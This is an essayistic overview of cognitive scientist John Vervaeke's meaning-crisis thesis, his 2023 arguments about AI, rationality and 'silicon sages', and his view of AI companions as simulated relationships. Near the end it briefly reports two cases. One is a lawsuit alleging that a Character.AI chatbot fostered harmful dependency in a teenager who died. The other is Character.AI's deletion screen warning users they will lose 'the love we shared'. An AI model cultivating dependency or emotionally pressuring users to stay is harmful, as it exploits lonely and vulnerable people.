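# John Vervaeke on AI, simulated relationships and the meaning crisis

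## The meaning crisis: Vervaeke's diagnosis before chatbots

John Vervaeke is a cognitive scientist and associate professor at the University of Toronto who studies intelligence, rationality and wisdom. Outside the university, people know him mainly for *Awakening from the Meaning Crisis*, a fifty-part lecture series on YouTube. Since 2023 he has warned that artificial intelligence may worsen the meaning crisis. He bases these warnings on an older diagnosis, much of which he set out with Christopher Mastropietro and Filip Miscevic in *Zombies in Western Culture* (2017). They treat the zombie of popular film, mindless and homeless, as an image of modern Western life.

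Vervaeke argues that modern Western societies have gradually been losing the practices earlier societies had for dealing with self-deception and despair, along with the shared picture of the world that made sense of those practices and the communities that kept them going. He calls this combined loss the "meaning crisis." He summarizes the view in *Meaning at Risk in the Age of Automated Information Processing*, an essay posted on 9 May 2024 by Humanum Review, a journal of a Catholic institute in Washington. The essay appeared a year and a half after the release of ChatGPT, so it cannot show by itself what he thought before chatbots, but the main parts of its argument already appear in the 2017 book and in interviews from 2021 and 2022.

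The meaning crisis concerns meaning *in* life, a person's felt connection to herself, to other people and to the world. Vervaeke is agnostic about whether there is also a meaning *of* life, some cosmic plan that a person must discover. In 2022, on the Lex Fridman Podcast's *John Vervaeke* episode, he offered a rough test for sources of meaning, which is to ask what you would want to go on existing if you were gone, and how you are connected to it.

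### How a mind finds what matters

The diagnosis starts from a problem in cognitive science. At any moment, far more information is available to an organism than it has time to examine, and it would die before it finished checking what to discard. A mind therefore has to ignore most of this information without examining it, and still find what it needs. Vervaeke calls this relevance realization, using "realize" to mean both becoming aware of something and making it actual.

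Vervaeke gives three arguments, each borrowed from a philosopher, that a mind does not work out what is relevant by reasoning. The first, from John Searle, is that every mental representation is partial. To see an object as a cup is to pick out the few of its countless properties that bear on the task at hand, so the sorting has already happened by the time the representation exists. The second, from Jerry Fodor, is about inference. The proposition "today will be windy" has endless logical implications, which are the same for everybody. Logic cannot determine which of them matter, because that depends on whether a person means to go sailing, fly a kite or stay in and watch films.

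The argument about rules comes from Harold Brown. Suppose someone adopts the rule "be kind." What counts as kind differs for a child, a friend and a stranger; a hug that comforts a child may well alarm a stranger. One could add rules saying which sort of kindness suits which person, but those rules would need further rules for applying them, and so on without end. At some point the person has to rely on the skill of judging well.

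These arguments are strong against explicit rules and formal inference, but they do not fully support Vervaeke's conclusion that "computation" cannot explain relevance. He defines mental computation as the rule-governed handling of a proposition's implications. A system that learns from examples, without anyone stating the rules, falls outside that definition, and the arguments do not show that such a system could not determine what is relevant.

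Vervaeke models his positive account of relevance on Darwin's theory of evolution. In the last of five interviews with the podcaster Jim Rutt, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 147*, he points out that the things people find relevant share nothing except that people find them relevant. They may be large or small, near or far, and what matters now may not matter a second later. Biological fitness is similar, since one animal survives because it is big and another because it is small. Darwin dealt with this by describing a process that keeps redefining fitness as the environment changes, rather than listing the traits that make an animal fit. Vervaeke proposes that relevance evolves in the same way.

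Every judgment that something is relevant is also a judgment that other things are not, and because people must ignore things without examining them, they will sometimes ignore the wrong ones. A person may later have an insight and see that something she dismissed matters after all, but she may also get carried away by whatever is most striking, whether or not it is real. *Zombies in Western Culture* draws on Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* to explain how this becomes self-deception. People cannot strictly lie to themselves, since no one can know that her account holds $1,000 and believe that it holds $100,000, but they can steer their attention. A man who knows that a brand of beer will not make him attractive may still buy it after watching the advertisement, and the more he attends to the pleasing image, the more it attracts his attention. He cannot get rid of this mechanism, because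 he needs the same selective attention to cope with the world at all. He can only keep correcting it, and skill at that correction is a large part of what Vervaeke means by wisdom.

### Four kinds of knowing

If relevance comes before propositions, then a good deal of knowing must be more basic than statements. Vervaeke distinguishes four kinds of knowing. Propositional knowing is knowing that something is so, and procedural knowing is knowing how to do something. Perspectival knowing is knowing what a situation is like from within it, including what stands out and whether to look closely or step back. Participatory knowing, the hardest to grasp, comes from taking up a role in a setting that fits it. A teacher knows a classroom by being a teacher in it, and without teachers and students the room would not be a classroom. In an example from the 2017 book, a man cuts some flowers and takes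 them to the woman he lives with, and the gift makes him a lover, her the beloved and the building a home.

Vervaeke proposes reserving "semantic meaning" for the propositional level and using "meaning in life" for the other three, because people who call their lives meaningful are reporting that they fit somewhere, and that fit comes from skills, ways of seeing and roles. A person could hold many true beliefs and still lack it. He calls the modern habit of counting only propositional knowledge as knowledge "propositional tyranny."

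### What secularization removed

Self-deception can enter at any of these levels, so no single technique will catch it. Vervaeke's remedy is an "ecology of practices," a set of disciplines such as meditation and dialogue whose strengths and weaknesses offset one another. He now promotes particular practices and communities of this kind. Members of a community learn by watching and imitating one another, since hardly anyone learns a skill or a role from statements, and they correct one another's self-deception. The shared worldview gives them reasons to do the practices and connects the practices to the rest of life.

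In Vervaeke's account, religion used to hold all this together. He does not call for everyone to return to traditional religion, which he says is not viable for very many people. *An Introduction to the Genealogy of the Meaning Crisis*, the sixth chapter of the zombie book, gives the closing of the monasteries in Protestant countries as an example of how religion's role was lost. Universities had taught knowledge while monasteries trained people in wisdom, and after the Reformation only the universities were left. Vervaeke sees the result when he asks his students where they go for information, knowledge and wisdom. They hold up their phones for information and say science, with some hesitation, for knowledge, but the question about wisdom meets an anxious silence. Many are "nones," people with no religious affiliation, who put together their own practices without a tradition or teacher to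 correct them.

The 2017 book's most vivid evidence of what losing a worldview can do is the story of Grassy Narrows, an Anishinaabe community in northwestern Ontario. In 1963 Canadian officials moved it to a new reserve with better houses, electricity and access to schools. The old settlement's layout, with each clan's compound set apart from the others, had helped people understand their place in the community, but the new reserve put everyone close together. By 1970 violence, drinking and suicide had risen steeply. The authors conclude that the officials provided housing but destroyed the community's home. Mercury dumped upstream was also poisoning the residents, which makes the effect of the move harder to isolate. The authors acknowledge this in a footnote but answer that, by the community's own account, the trouble began with the move.

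### The virtual exodus

Vervaeke had a model of technology as a substitute for meaning before he applied the idea to AI. He calls it the "virtual exodus," a reference to Edward Castronova's 2008 book on online games. The term means that some people come to prefer virtual worlds to the real one. His fullest written account is in the 2024 essay, but his interest in the subject is older. Walter (2022), in *John Vervaeke with Damien Walter*, lists the addictiveness of video games among the topics the two men discussed in October 2020.

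The example uses a standard analysis of meaning in life by the psychologists Frank Martela and Michael Steger, who divide it into coherence, purpose and significance. A life has coherence when it makes sense to the person living it, and purpose when an overarching goal orders her smaller ones. It has significance when it connects her to something real and important, by which she can judge whether her life is going well. An ordinary video game has clear rules that make its world coherent, and a quest that gives everything the player does a purpose. As she levels up, she can see that she is getting better. Vervaeke infers from the pull of such games, which can amount to addiction, that players are missing these things elsewhere.

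The three features match the three "orders" whose collapse Vervaeke and colleagues traced in 2017. In their account, medieval Europeans lived in a cosmos whose structure the mind could grasp, inside a story running from creation to redemption, with a ladder of being that a soul could climb. Levelling up in a game is a small-scale version of that climb. Ockham, Luther, Copernicus and Galileo each helped to take this medieval worldview apart.

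The example is weak evidence. A well-made game might appeal just as much to someone whose life is full, and Vervaeke cites no measurement of players' lives before they started. The example is more useful as an account of how a substitute works, and the 2017 book adds to that account. The authors discuss superhero fandoms and other invented mythologies, and argue that because these are virtual, they fail to provide close relationships, one of the main things people want from them. But the authors don't blame the technology. They note that internet and mobile phone users had somewhat larger and more diverse social networks than non-users, which suggested to them that people were turning to the technology because they were already disconnected.

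The essay treats AI the same way. Vervaeke begins with T. S. Eliot's lines about wisdom lost in knowledge and knowledge lost in information. Because Eliot wrote them long before current AI systems existed, Vervaeke reasons that AI "only represents a stage" in the process, though "perhaps a worryingly late one." (He uses "artificial general intelligence" loosely, for systems already in use.) In his account, AI unsettles people's sense of their intelligence and their place in the world when they already have more information than they can use and nowhere to go for wisdom. If that is right, restricting AI would not repair the underlying loss, which helps to explain why he has also called for a theological response. But his claim depends on the crisis having begun before AI, which a few lines of verse cannot establish.

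### Do surveys show a crisis?

A critic on the website Integral World asks this with good reason, since Vervaeke himself admits that the surveys conflict. On Nate Hagens's podcast The Great Simplification (2025), he cited a 2019 British survey in which, as he remembered it, 85 percent of people aged 19 to 39 said their lives were meaningless. He contrasted this with academic work in which people report fairly meaningful lives.

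The British figure needs correcting, and its source is poor, a poll of 1,500 people for the yogurt drink company Yakult UK. The Sun's *Nine in ten young Brits believe their life lacks purpose* (2019) gave the result as 89 percent of those aged 16 to 29, against 55 percent of people over 60. ShelfLife's *Yakult wants to help young people find their purpose* (2019), a trade-press report, presents the survey as publicity for a campaign built on the Japanese idea of *ikigai*, or reason for living. The wording is also uncertain. In the version that Grocery Trader printed, 80 percent of all respondents said they "sometimes" feel their lives lack purpose, which plenty of contented people could also say. A poll unconnected to Yakult had milder results. According to YouGov's *Does life have meaning?*, 59 percent of Britons think they have lived a meaningful life and 23 percent think they have not,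 while 30 percent of those aged 16 to 39 see no meaning in life.

The academic work is almost certainly *Life Is Pretty Meaningful* (Heintzelman and King, 2014), which is much more substantial. Heintzelman and King gathered six representative American surveys and one global poll. Gallup ran the global poll in 2007 with 137,678 people in 132 countries, and 91 percent said that their lives had an important purpose or meaning. Heintzelman and King also collected average scores from published studies that used two standard questionnaires. On the newer questionnaire, 27,635 people averaged 4.56 on a scale from 1 to 7, and only 10 of the 122 group averages fell below the midpoint. Even 21 hospitalized alcoholics, who took the older questionnaire in 1964, averaged 4.47.

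Heintzelman and King also argue that if people need meaning to survive, it must be common, because a species can't survive if it needs something that is nearly impossible to get. Vervaeke agrees that connection is "not optional" but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. The two positions can be reconciled if people need meaning to live well, since they can go short of that for a long time without dying. But Vervaeke then needs a way to detect the shortage.

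On the podcast, he replies that the two surveys don't measure quite the same thing, and that one cannot simply ask people whether their lives are meaningful. The first point is fair. Published comments on the 2014 review raised related worries. Hill, Burrow and colleagues (2015), in *Life Is Pretty Meaningful and/or Purposeful?*, objected that the review ran meaning and purpose together, and Jeffery and Shackelford (2015) wanted a sharper distinction between perceiving meaning and there being any. People's ratings of meaning also change easily. In one experiment that Heintzelman and King describe, people who had just looked at sixteen photographs of trees in seasonal order rated their lives as more meaningful than people who saw the same pictures shuffled. People also gave lower ratings after being left out of a ball-tossing game, even when a computer excluded them. It is hard to believe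 that such answers measure how well a person's whole way of life fits the world.

The second half of the reply is harder for him to defend. In the 2022 Fridman interview, he defined meaning in life as whatever makes people *rate* their lives as more meaningful and worth living, so he cannot dismiss those ratings when they are high.

He instead offers a pattern of symptoms. On The Great Simplification he lists loneliness, depression, anxiety and addiction, then conspiracy-minded spirituality and politics conducted with religious fervor, and also healthier responses such as the revival of mindfulness and Stoicism. He also counts as a symptom people who call themselves spiritual but not religious and say their lives are very meaningful. The list is so broad that it is difficult to say what a society without a meaning crisis would look like, since both misery and some kinds of contentment count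 as evidence of one.

Some of the symptoms can be checked, and the evidence is mixed. *Zombies in Western Culture* puts great weight on suicide, citing a 60 percent rise in the worldwide rate over 45 years. At a later workshop on the symptoms of the crisis, transcribed in Petersonsphere's *Second Discussion*, a speaker said that suicide was falling globally but rising in North America and among the young. The book also wrongly concludes that a 60 percent rise in suicides implies a 1,500 percent rise in attempts. It assumes a constant 25 attempts for every suicide, so attempts would also have risen by 60 percent.

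So the reply defends the diagnosis against the surveys but makes its broadest form close to untestable. Narrower versions are easier to test. "Crisis" implies a change over time, which repeated measurements of the same population could show or rule out, but the Yakult poll and the averages in the 2014 review cannot. Vervaeke's account also predicts that people who take part in a religious community will tend to have more meaning in life than people who do not, and the evidence leans toward supporting this. In the YouGov poll, 77 percent of practicing believers thought they had lived a meaningful life, against 53 percent of the non-religious. The University of Bristol's *Social connections and health are key to meaning in life* reports that, among 3,337 people followed through their twenties and into their early thirties, those who believed in a god or attended a place of worship tended to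 report more meaning. The researchers think the friendships people make at church may explain this. Vervaeke could accept that, since community is part of his account, but it would leave open how much the practices and the worldview contribute.

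## 2023 to early 2024: AI as a spiritual challenge, and the response he called for

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model. Vervaeke spent about three weeks preparing a response and posted it in April as a video essay of nearly two hours, *AI: The Coming Thresholds and The Path We Must Take*. The essay has a scientific, a philosophical and a spiritual part. He ended it by calling the moment a *kairos*, a decisive turning point, perhaps the greatest the world had seen. He summarized and defended the argument in Climbing Mount Sophia, a panel that came out in March 2024. The other speakers were Jonathan Pageau, an Orthodox Christian icon carver who lectures on symbolism, and D. C. Schindler, a Catholic philosopher.

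William Benzon (2023) wrote the blog post *An interesting video about the implications of current AI (GPT)* when he was thirty minutes into Vervaeke's video. He thought it was tacky of Vervaeke to bill himself as an "Internationally Acclaimed Cognitive Scientist" and odd of him to refer to himself in the third person. Benzon still found the video worth hearing because Vervaeke saw both how powerful the technology was and how deeply it challenged people's sense of who they are.

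### Power without understanding

The scientific part rests on John Searle's distinction between weak and strong AI. Weak AI is a machine that does something people used to do, as cash machines do the work of bank tellers, but building it teaches us nothing about the mind. Strong AI would be a machine that really is intelligent, and building one would help explain what intelligence is. Vervaeke traces the ambition to build strong AI to Thomas Hobbes, who proposed that thinking is computation. Vervaeke thinks anyone who claims to have achieved it must answer Descartes, who asked how matter without purpose or meaning could seek the truth.

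By that standard GPT-4 was a disappointment, because it relied so heavily on human judgment. People's judgments about what is relevant shape which words tend to follow which in their writing. People have also organized the internet around what catches their attention, and human raters corrected the model's answers. A model that learns from all this can reproduce good judgments without explaining how anyone makes them, and scientists learn nothing from it about how a chimpanzee, which has no language, is intelligent. Vervaeke says he had worried since about 2001 that engineers would hack their way to powerful AI before anyone understood it. He compares the result to the early atomic tests, when people stood and watched the explosions because they did not understand radiation.

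He was more generous in *John Vervaeke Live Q and A* (2023), the day before he planned to record the essay. He said deep learning compresses information and generates variations, much as evolution selects and varies, and he had argued in a 2012 paper that relevance realization works this way. He took GPT-4's success as support for some of his main claims. His older case against computation did not cover systems that learn from examples, and he now accepted that such systems perform part of relevance realization.

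Vervaeke also argued, less convincingly, that GPT-4 lacked general intelligence. It scored near the top on a law exam, but he thought its summaries of one of his talks were no better than a mediocre high-school student's. Psychologists speak of general intelligence because people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. They find this correlation by comparing many people, so Vervaeke would have to compare many programs to show that it is missing among them, and he relied on the uneven scores of one.

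### Intelligence is not rationality

In the philosophical part, Vervaeke defines rationality as the ability to deal with the self-deception that intelligence brings. More intelligence does not guarantee more rationality. Among people, he says, differences in intelligence account for perhaps 30 percent of the differences in rationality. A person has to care about being wrong to correct her own errors, and GPT-4 made things up without caring. He concluded that companies were building machines that would be "highly intelligent and highly irrational."

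Vervaeke argues that AI lacks this concern because it has no needs. In a later interview, Into the Impossible's *Mentoring the Machines*, he contrasts a fire with a paramecium. Both organize themselves, but the paramecium also moves toward food and away from poison, because it has to keep making itself to exist. This self-making is called autopoiesis. In his view, only a being that makes itself has anything at stake, so only such a being can care about one piece of information more than another. "I don't think there's artificial intelligence without artificial life," he told the panel.

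That sentence is hard to reconcile with the distinction he had just drawn. If only living things are intelligent, GPT-4 was not an intelligence at all, so it could not be an irrational one. The day before the recording, he said in a single answer that the model was highly intelligent and that it did not really have intelligence yet. He seems to be using the word in two senses, one for solving problems and the other for having problems of one's own.

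The second sense depends heavily on autopoiesis, about which Benzon had a more serious doubt. He tends to regard autopoiesis and emergence as "stand-ins for things we don't understand." His doubt has some merit, because swimming toward food is very different from caring about truth. Vervaeke answers that evolution reuses what it has, as it did when it adapted the tongue for speech. This makes the change from one to the other believable, but it doesn't explain how an engineer could bring it about.

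Schindler doubted that an engineer could do it. Researchers look for intelligent behavior, he said, but intelligence is a way of being before it is a way of acting. Living things, in the words of the Christian creed, are "begotten, not made." Each has a unity that comes before its parts and that it passes on to its offspring, whereas a maker puts parts together.

Vervaeke agreed that intelligence requires life, but compared it to flight. Only living things could once fly, yet nobody thinks a plane merely simulates flight, and his own flight had really taken him to Dallas. Schindler replied that a plane can fly without being a bird or having any experience of being one. The analogy shows that people can sometimes make the real thing in a new way. But flying is an activity, so the analogy cannot settle the matter for someone who denies that intelligence is mainly an activity. Vervaeke's better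 answer is that the attempt to build intelligent machines might fail, and that failure would be good evidence that living things have something machines cannot get.

### Thresholds, and who decides at them

Vervaeke dismissed the 2023 forecasts of utopia or extinction within a year because he thought both came from extending a single curve. He spoke of "thresholds," points at which people have to choose whether to go on. One is giving machines bodies, which would require committing huge amounts of metal, transport and money. Another is making them rational, which in his view means making them alive in some sense and so raises the question of what people would owe them. He also thinks there would have to be many such machines, because they would need to recognize and correct one another, as members of a culture do. If developers stop short of this, they will keep releasing ever more powerful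 imitations of intelligence that cannot correct themselves.

Vervaeke expected progress to slow down at certain thresholds, such as making machines rational or conscious. In "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" (November 2026), the AI evaluator METR found no general slowdown. The length of the tasks, mostly in software, that models complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. That does not refute him, since developers may not yet have reached those thresholds.

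Talk of choice also raises the question of who will choose. According to Benzon's notes, Vervaeke and his colleagues worried that the pornography industry and the military would drive most of the development of embodied AI. Neither has an obvious reason to want a machine that cares about truth. On the panel, Pageau objected more broadly that companies rush to adopt AI because they fear coming last, so no one heeds warnings. He pointed out that Elon Musk had called OpenAI the most dangerous thing in the world and then built a rival model.

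Vervaeke granted most of this. He said that people inside the companies, whom he would not name, were listening to him, and he put the chance of making a difference well below 70 percent but significantly above zero. He also argued that as machines grow more powerful, their mistakes will cost millions, so investors will want machines that correct themselves, and that real self-correction requires caring.

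The last step does not follow, because a company can reduce its losses with better training, or with a second system that checks the first, without building anything that cares. It might well prefer these options, because a machine with concerns of its own could refuse to do the work.

### What becomes of religion

In the spiritual part, Vervaeke expects that as machines match the abilities by which people used to define themselves, some people will give in and become cyborgs. Others will look for their humanity in the capacity to grow beyond oneself, which he calls spirit, and in the felt life of the body, which he calls soul. Because both are hard to put into words, a machine built from words can't easily acquire them. But he also expects these machines to discredit many religious images of spirit and soul, because those images assume that humans are unique. People would then need religion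 more just as its inherited language became harder to believe. He therefore thinks theology will become central again, and that Christianity and other religions will have to innovate in fundamental ways.

Vervaeke described the danger in Voices with Vervaeke, a 2023 conversation with Ryan Barton, the executive director of his foundation. Some believers reassure themselves that AI will never be genuinely intelligent. Vervaeke says a faith that depends on this claim will look "ridiculous" if machines come to do everything a person can do, and do it better. He also warns against retreating to the idea of a soul that has nothing to do with consciousness, memory or skill. He was brought up with this idea, and even as a child he wondered why he should care what happened to such a soul. He likens caring about it to caring about the heat his body gives off.

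The warning works well against predictions about performance, such as the claim that no machine will ever write a moving prayer, because they may turn out to be false. It has much less force against Schindler, who could watch a machine outdo everyone at everything and still deny that it was alive. No test score could refute that position, though Vervaeke might call it dualism.

Even the spirit and soul that Vervaeke relies on might not always set people apart, because he believes engineers could in principle build machines with bodies and a capacity for self-transcendence. He made a stronger point to Barton, that the value of growing beyond oneself is relative to the being that does the growing, so a person's progress is worth no less because something else started higher or went further. A religion that accepted this would not need human beings to be unique. Vervaeke cites no study of believers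 to show that people are turning to the spirit and the body because of AI. He argues from what the machines lack.

### Rearing silicon sages

Vervaeke thinks programmed rules cannot solve the alignment problem, the task of making AI systems act in line with human interests. He had argued long before that no rule can determine how it should be applied, and he now added that a machine able to remake itself could outgrow any rule its builders gave it. He proposed that developers ask instead, "What would it be for these machines to flourish for themselves?"

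Vervaeke wants people to raise machines to care about what is true, good and beautiful, much as parents raise a child to care about good conduct rather than installing it, with no guarantee of success. He thinks a machine that cared about truth would discover that even a vast intelligence grasps very little of reality, which should make it humble. Such a machine might become as wise as Socrates or the Buddha, or wiser, and he calls these possible beings "silicon sages." On the panel he summarized the proposal as "align them to God," though he said he was speaking non-theistically.

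He sees three possible outcomes. The machines might become enlightened and help people do the same. They might fail to become enlightened, and people would learn what is special about themselves. Or they might become enlightened and leave, as in the film *Her*, though he thinks this is the least likely outcome.

The joke points to a weakness in the plan: caring about truth and being humble before the universe do not obviously lead to kindness toward people. An astronomer can readily admit how little she knows and still be cold to her own family. Vervaeke's evidence comes from history, where enlightened people have tended to extend their compassion to other creatures and to reality itself. But that record includes only humans, and it leaves out anyone who found the truth and stayed indifferent, because people recognize sages partly by their compassion.

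The plan would require engineers to look beyond language models to two other lines of research, artificial life and robots that learn socially. Vervaeke says some of his students are working on artificial life. He also wants the text that models learn from to contain far more wisdom. This is hard to reconcile with his view that statements capture only a small part of wisdom. Wiser text might help models imitate wisdom better, but by his account they would still only be imitating it.

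Vervaeke bases what he asks of everyone else on a difference between intelligence and wisdom. A child who is fed, spared from violence and talked to will become intelligent, so engineers have always had plenty of intelligent people to copy. Wisdom takes deliberate cultivation, and he doubts that many of the people building AI have much of it. Making wise machines therefore requires wise people first, to serve as models and, in effect, as parents. In practice, this means tackling the meaning crisis. This is the most defensible part of his proposal, because that work would be worth doing even if nobody ever built a wise machine.

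Vervaeke worked with the publisher Shawn Coyne, who turned the essay into a book for general readers. In their announcement, *NEW AI Book* (2023), they say that the solution has to come from "the commons" rather than the state or the market. By this they mean the ordinary cooperation of neighbors who watch one another's children and help out after a snowstorm. They would welcome the new machines as they would a new family on the street, even telling them which day the garbage goes out. But they do not explain how neighbors would get any say over systems that large companies own and train.

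Coyne and Vervaeke planned four parts, to come out between August and November 2023. The first, *Mentoring the Machines* (2023), was 114 pages long and came out on schedule. The second was out by the time of the panel, but Coyne was still working on the third when the two men spoke to Into the Impossible. The fourth was to contain their recommendations on alignment.

### What Christianity might contribute

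In the essay, Vervaeke had suggested that Christianity had little to offer here and asked what silicon sages could have to do with the Son of God. Barton, a Christian who runs a technology company, objected to this in Voices with Vervaeke. He first conceded that Christians should stop using the Book of Revelation to forecast the future of AI, because 2,000 years of such attempts at prediction have all failed, and that they should not declare it certain that a machine can never have a soul.

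He then turned to C. S. Lewis's space novels, whose hero meets intelligent beings on Mars and Venus. Those on Venus are majestic and have not fallen into sin. As Barton remembers it, Lewis compares the evil done on Mars to a line, the evil on Earth to a square, and the evil that threatens Venus to a cube, so each world needs a greater redemption than the last. Barton takes from this that the more capable a being is, the more depends on how others form it, and that Christians already have a way of imagining nonhuman minds that may be better than ours.

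His other resource is *agape*, the self-giving love by which a parent helps a child become a person, and he wants people to "love up" AI in the same way. In his example, Barton had inherited a stern reaction to spills from his Puritan ancestors and saw his children growing anxious about them, so he poured a cup of water over the dinner table to show them that spills were all right. The story is also a warning to anyone who hopes to raise machines, because parents pass on their faults before they notice them.

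Vervaeke was partly persuaded. He agreed that *agape* has its best philosophical home in Christianity and admitted he had been a little too harsh. He would not retract what he had said, but he accepted the conversation as an amendment to it. He still pressed Barton on what Christians should do if a silicon sage proved as profound as Jesus, and Barton said they should rejoice. Vervaeke then suggested that Christians could still regard Jesus as the incarnation most relevant to human self-transcendence. Many Christians would find that far too little, and Barton was careful to add that he meant nothing against the Nicene Creed. Because the two men are friends and colleagues who already agreed on the project, their exchange suggests that a believer can take part in it but gives less reason to think that churches will.

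### Idols, and people who come to resemble machines

Pageau, who was harder to persuade, rejected the comparison between AI and children on the Climbing Mount Sophia panel because a child comes out of our nature, while a machine is something we make. He argued that whatever people make derives from them, so AI can only add to somebody's power or live as a parasite on human minds. In his view, people who treat it as a higher being will unknowingly hand authority to its owners, and this had already begun. The Quebec government had sent his daughter a survey asking whether students would be willing to tell their problems to an AI counselor, on the grounds that it would be free of human prejudice.

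Vervaeke answered that parents make their children too, through culture as well as biology. He shared the fear of idolatry and had chosen the word "sages" to rule out gods. He hoped people would relate to these machines as he relates to students who have surpassed him, some of whom come back to share what they have learned. Pageau doubted that such an industry could produce a sage. He said that wise people are usually almost invisible and that others often want to kill those who attract notice, whereas these machines would have enormous reach and a great deal of money behind them. Vervaeke replied that if a machine's intelligence can grow so far, its caring and humility might grow as far. That is possible, but he had based the essay on the observation that intelligence can grow without them.

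Schindler's most urgent worry was that people would adapt themselves to AI, as they tend to do with their tools. He said discussions of alignment usually assume that only the machines will change. When a drug relieves part of a psychological disorder, for example, people start to reinterpret the mind to suit the drug. If AI designs their homes, plans their bus routes and writes their music, and if it is as heartless as Vervaeke says, they may pick up heartless habits from it. Vervaeke agreed that people might come to think less of their own humanity, but said this was not inevitable. Schindler's fear could come true without a machine that is alive or wise, because people can form habits around the chatbots they already have.

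## From late 2024: chatbots as a substitute for relationship, and the practices he sets against them

In November 2024 Vervaeke gave a two-part interview to Tom Bilyeu on his podcast Impact Theory. Bilyeu's description of the second part, *Can We Still Trust Reality*, lists among its topics the rise in youth suicide, the risks of AI for young minds, and AI's potential to "exploit our quest for meaning." In February of that year a fourteen-year-old, Sewell Setzer, had taken his own life. His mother, Megan Garcia, discovered that he had fallen in love with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app for talking to imitation characters. Machines Like Us' *Is a Chatbot Responsible for her Son’s Death* (2025) recounts that she sued the company, alleging that a "harmful dependency" and a lack of safeguards led to his death. Bilyeu's description does not connect the interview to that case.

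The description is weak evidence of Vervaeke's own view, since the phrase about exploiting the quest for meaning is Bilyeu's. One chapter heading compares young people's misuse of AI to the misuse of dangerous tools. Another, forty minutes later, is about aligning machines with truth, beauty and God, so Vervaeke seems to have expressed both fear and hope about AI in the same conversation.

In 2025 Vervaeke spoke at length about loneliness and love in two interviews, on The Great Simplification in January and on a PBS program in July, but did not bring up AI companions in either. He mentioned ChatGPT to PBS only as an example of the attempt to build general intelligence. Readers therefore have to infer most of his case against AI companions from what he says about substitutes in general.

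### Having and becoming

The main idea, which comes from the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm, is that people meet some needs by having things, such as food, water and shelter, and others by becoming someone. Vervaeke told The Great Simplification that there is nothing wrong with the having needs, and that control is the right attitude toward them. But a person becomes mature by facing what she can't control, and she can't buy maturity. To show how mixing up the two attitudes would soon end a relationship, Vervaeke imagined telling his partner that he is with her because she is easy to manipulate and he likes having her in his power.

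Modal confusion is trying to meet a need to become someone by having something. A person who needs to grow up buys a car, and a person who needs love looks for a lot of sex. Vervaeke compares this to living on junk food, which provides plenty of calories but little nourishment. Because the person has misread her need, she decides she hasn't had enough and goes back for more. His host, Nate Hagens, suggested that pornography and gambling work the same way, and Vervaeke agreed.

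In PBS's *Finding Meaning Through our Common Connections* (2025), Vervaeke warns of a substitute that is not artificial, calling romance "a very dangerous surrogate" for religion. People search for "the one," who is supposed to give their lives meaning, make them wise and put everything right. "No human being can bear that," he says, which is why people name relationships as both their best source of meaning and their worst source of suffering. He thinks any such surrogate will either disappoint people or capture them as an idol does.

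If he is right, the problem is expecting a partner, human or not, to be one's whole world. A human partner who can't meet that expectation will eventually complain or leave, but software can keep responding indefinitely, so a person could go on asking too much of it for years.

### A nightly conversation

Suppose a woman moves to a new city, knows nobody there, and talks to an AI companion every night. It asks about the meeting she was dreading, and she never has to do anything for it in return. Vervaeke has not worked through a case like this, but his terms apply to it fairly easily.

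The companion meets her "having" needs well. She gets comfort when she wants it and can stop when she is tired. The priest Michael Baggot observes in *AI Companions* that such a system can seem to know a user's past and hopes better than her neighbors do. He also notes that the companies explicitly promise friendship, romance and love. In Vervaeke's account, a person gets those things by becoming a friend or a lover, so looking to the companion for them would be modal confusion.

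The woman has no one who needs her, and if she forgets to ask how her companion is, nobody will be hurt. Vervaeke's own example of a meaningful tie, having a child, is close to the opposite. New parents lose sleep, money and health, and he says that every measure of their well-being falls. He argues that people have children anyway because it connects them to something real beyond their own concerns.

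The conversations exercise his four kinds of knowing very unevenly. The woman gets plenty of propositional knowledge, such as facts and advice. She also gets some procedural practice, since putting a feeling into words is a skill, though she learns little about apologizing or waiting while someone else talks. The companion can suggest how her sister may have seen their last quarrel, which could improve her perspectival knowing. But if Vervaeke is right that the companion has no point of view, she can never discover that she has misread it. The conversations exercise participatory knowing least, because she can act as a friend but nobody takes up the matching role, as the beloved does for the man with the flowers in the 2017 book.

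His remarks on video games suggest how she might get stuck. A player becomes fully absorbed in the game, finds nothing like that outside it, and goes back. Vervaeke explains this difference with two findings about memory. People tend to do better on a test in the room where they learned the material, and students preparing for short essay questions do best by practicing short essays. Skills carry over when the practice resembles the use, but a game has little in common with the player's life, so what the player learns there doesn't carry over.

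For companions, though, the same principle allows for either help or harm. Talking to a chatbot is much more like talking to a friend than slaying monsters is like anything a player does at work, so some of what the woman practices at night should help her the next day, unless the ease of those talks makes her colleagues seem like too much trouble.

The journalist Nicolle Weeks similarly applies his ideas in *Why even the smartest minds mistake AI for a friend*. She describes conversational AI as moving into part of the gap that religion left, as a "relational presence" rather than a belief system. She also quotes Character.AI's account-deletion screen, which warns users that they will lose "the love we shared." A companion that needs nothing can still appear to need its user, which might give the woman some feeling of being needed and also helps the company keep a customer.

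### Why the relationship would be simulated

The premise of this argument comes from *What AI Can Never Be*, a lecture Vervaeke released on 30 May 2025. In it he separates intelligence, rationality, reasonableness and wisdom, which he thinks people confuse when they talk about AI (Vervaeke, 2025). He had already separated the first two in 2023, and he gave Hagens an example of a mistake that rationality is meant to catch. People who smelled gas in a dark room used to strike a match, because they wanted light and the heat of a match doesn't usually matter.

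In everyday speech, reasonableness also includes some regard for other people and the occasion. Someone can argue with perfect consistency at a funeral and still be unreasonable. Judging by the lecture's outline, wisdom aligns a person's different selves with one another, and the person's present concerns with those for later years.

Vervaeke now grants that models such as ChatGPT show forms of generalized intelligence, which is more than he allowed GPT-4 in 2023. He says they still lack embodiment, caring and participatory knowing. He argued earlier that only a being that has to keep itself going can care about anything, and that one that can't care has nothing at stake in a role such as friend. On this view, a model can write the woman a comforting message, but whether she sleeps that night makes no difference to the model.

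Vervaeke described love to PBS as "reciprocal opening," in which each person opens up to the other. Here only the woman can open up, though the conversation looks as if both sides do. He would therefore have to call the relationship simulated, however apt the chatbot's messages are.

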